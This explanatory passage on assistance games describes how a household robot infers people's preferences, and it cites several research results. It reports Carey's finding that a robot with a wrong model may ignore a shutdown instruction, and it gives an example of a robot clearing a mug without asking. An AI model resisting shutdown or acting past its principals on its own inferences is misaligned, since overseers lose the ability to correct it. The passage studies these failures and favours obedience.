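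An uncertain robot goes around only if it also plans cautiously, for example by comparing the worst cases. If the three values are equally likely, their average is 0, and crossing still scores 3 points more than the detour. In the worst case, crossing scores 3 − 20 = −17 relative to the detour, so a cautious robot goes around. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tested cautious planning in a small simulated world where lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. It helped the robot avoid the lava, even though the reward, taken literally, gave no penalty for crossing it.

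But a new house is full of unfamiliar things, and a robot that assumes the worst about all of them may never reach the table. It also has to recognise the carpet as new, which it can't do if its cameras or model don't distinguish carpet from floor.

### When the robot misreads people

To learn what people want from what they do, a robot needs a model of how people choose. Researchers often assume that people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it:

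probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × its value)

where β measures how reliably people pick what is best for them. Suppose Anna leaves her mug at the edge of the desk on nine mornings out of ten and in the middle on the other. With β at 1, the robot infers that she values the edge by ln 9, or about 2.2 points, more than the middle. But Anna may simply be careless. A robot that learned from her habit would put her coffee where it is most likely to fall.

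More observations don't necessarily correct this. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of choosing. Anna might like the edge and choose well, or dislike it and choose badly. The paper also shows that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the right one, so the robot needs some assumptions about people that it can't get from their behaviour alone.

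People can supply some of those assumptions, for instance by telling the robot that Anna doesn't want her mug to fall. A general model could supply many more, since it has already learned that people are careless with mugs. But the robot would inherit the model's mistakes about people.

A wrong assumption can also remove the robot's reason to ask. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that a robot in an assistance game may ignore an instruction to shut down if its model of the person or the reward is wrong. Similarly, if the robot assumes that people never drink coffee cold, it might estimate a 97% chance that Anna has finished with her cold coffee. That is above 95%, so it clears the mug without asking. If she still wants the coffee 30% of the time, the robot averages 0.5 points per mug instead of the 3 it would earn by asking.

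*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot that correctly infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order. That advantage can disappear when the robot's model leaves out something people care about. The paper therefore suggests that robots should lean towards obedience.

Assistance games have also been hard to compute for anything larger than toy problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where it had to infer which of an enormous number of possible buildings a person had in mind. In a test with real players, it reduced the number of actions they needed. The assistant can guess and be corrected because a misplaced block in Minecraft is easy to remove, but a kitchen robot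 that guesses wrong about a hot drink may burn someone before it can be corrected.
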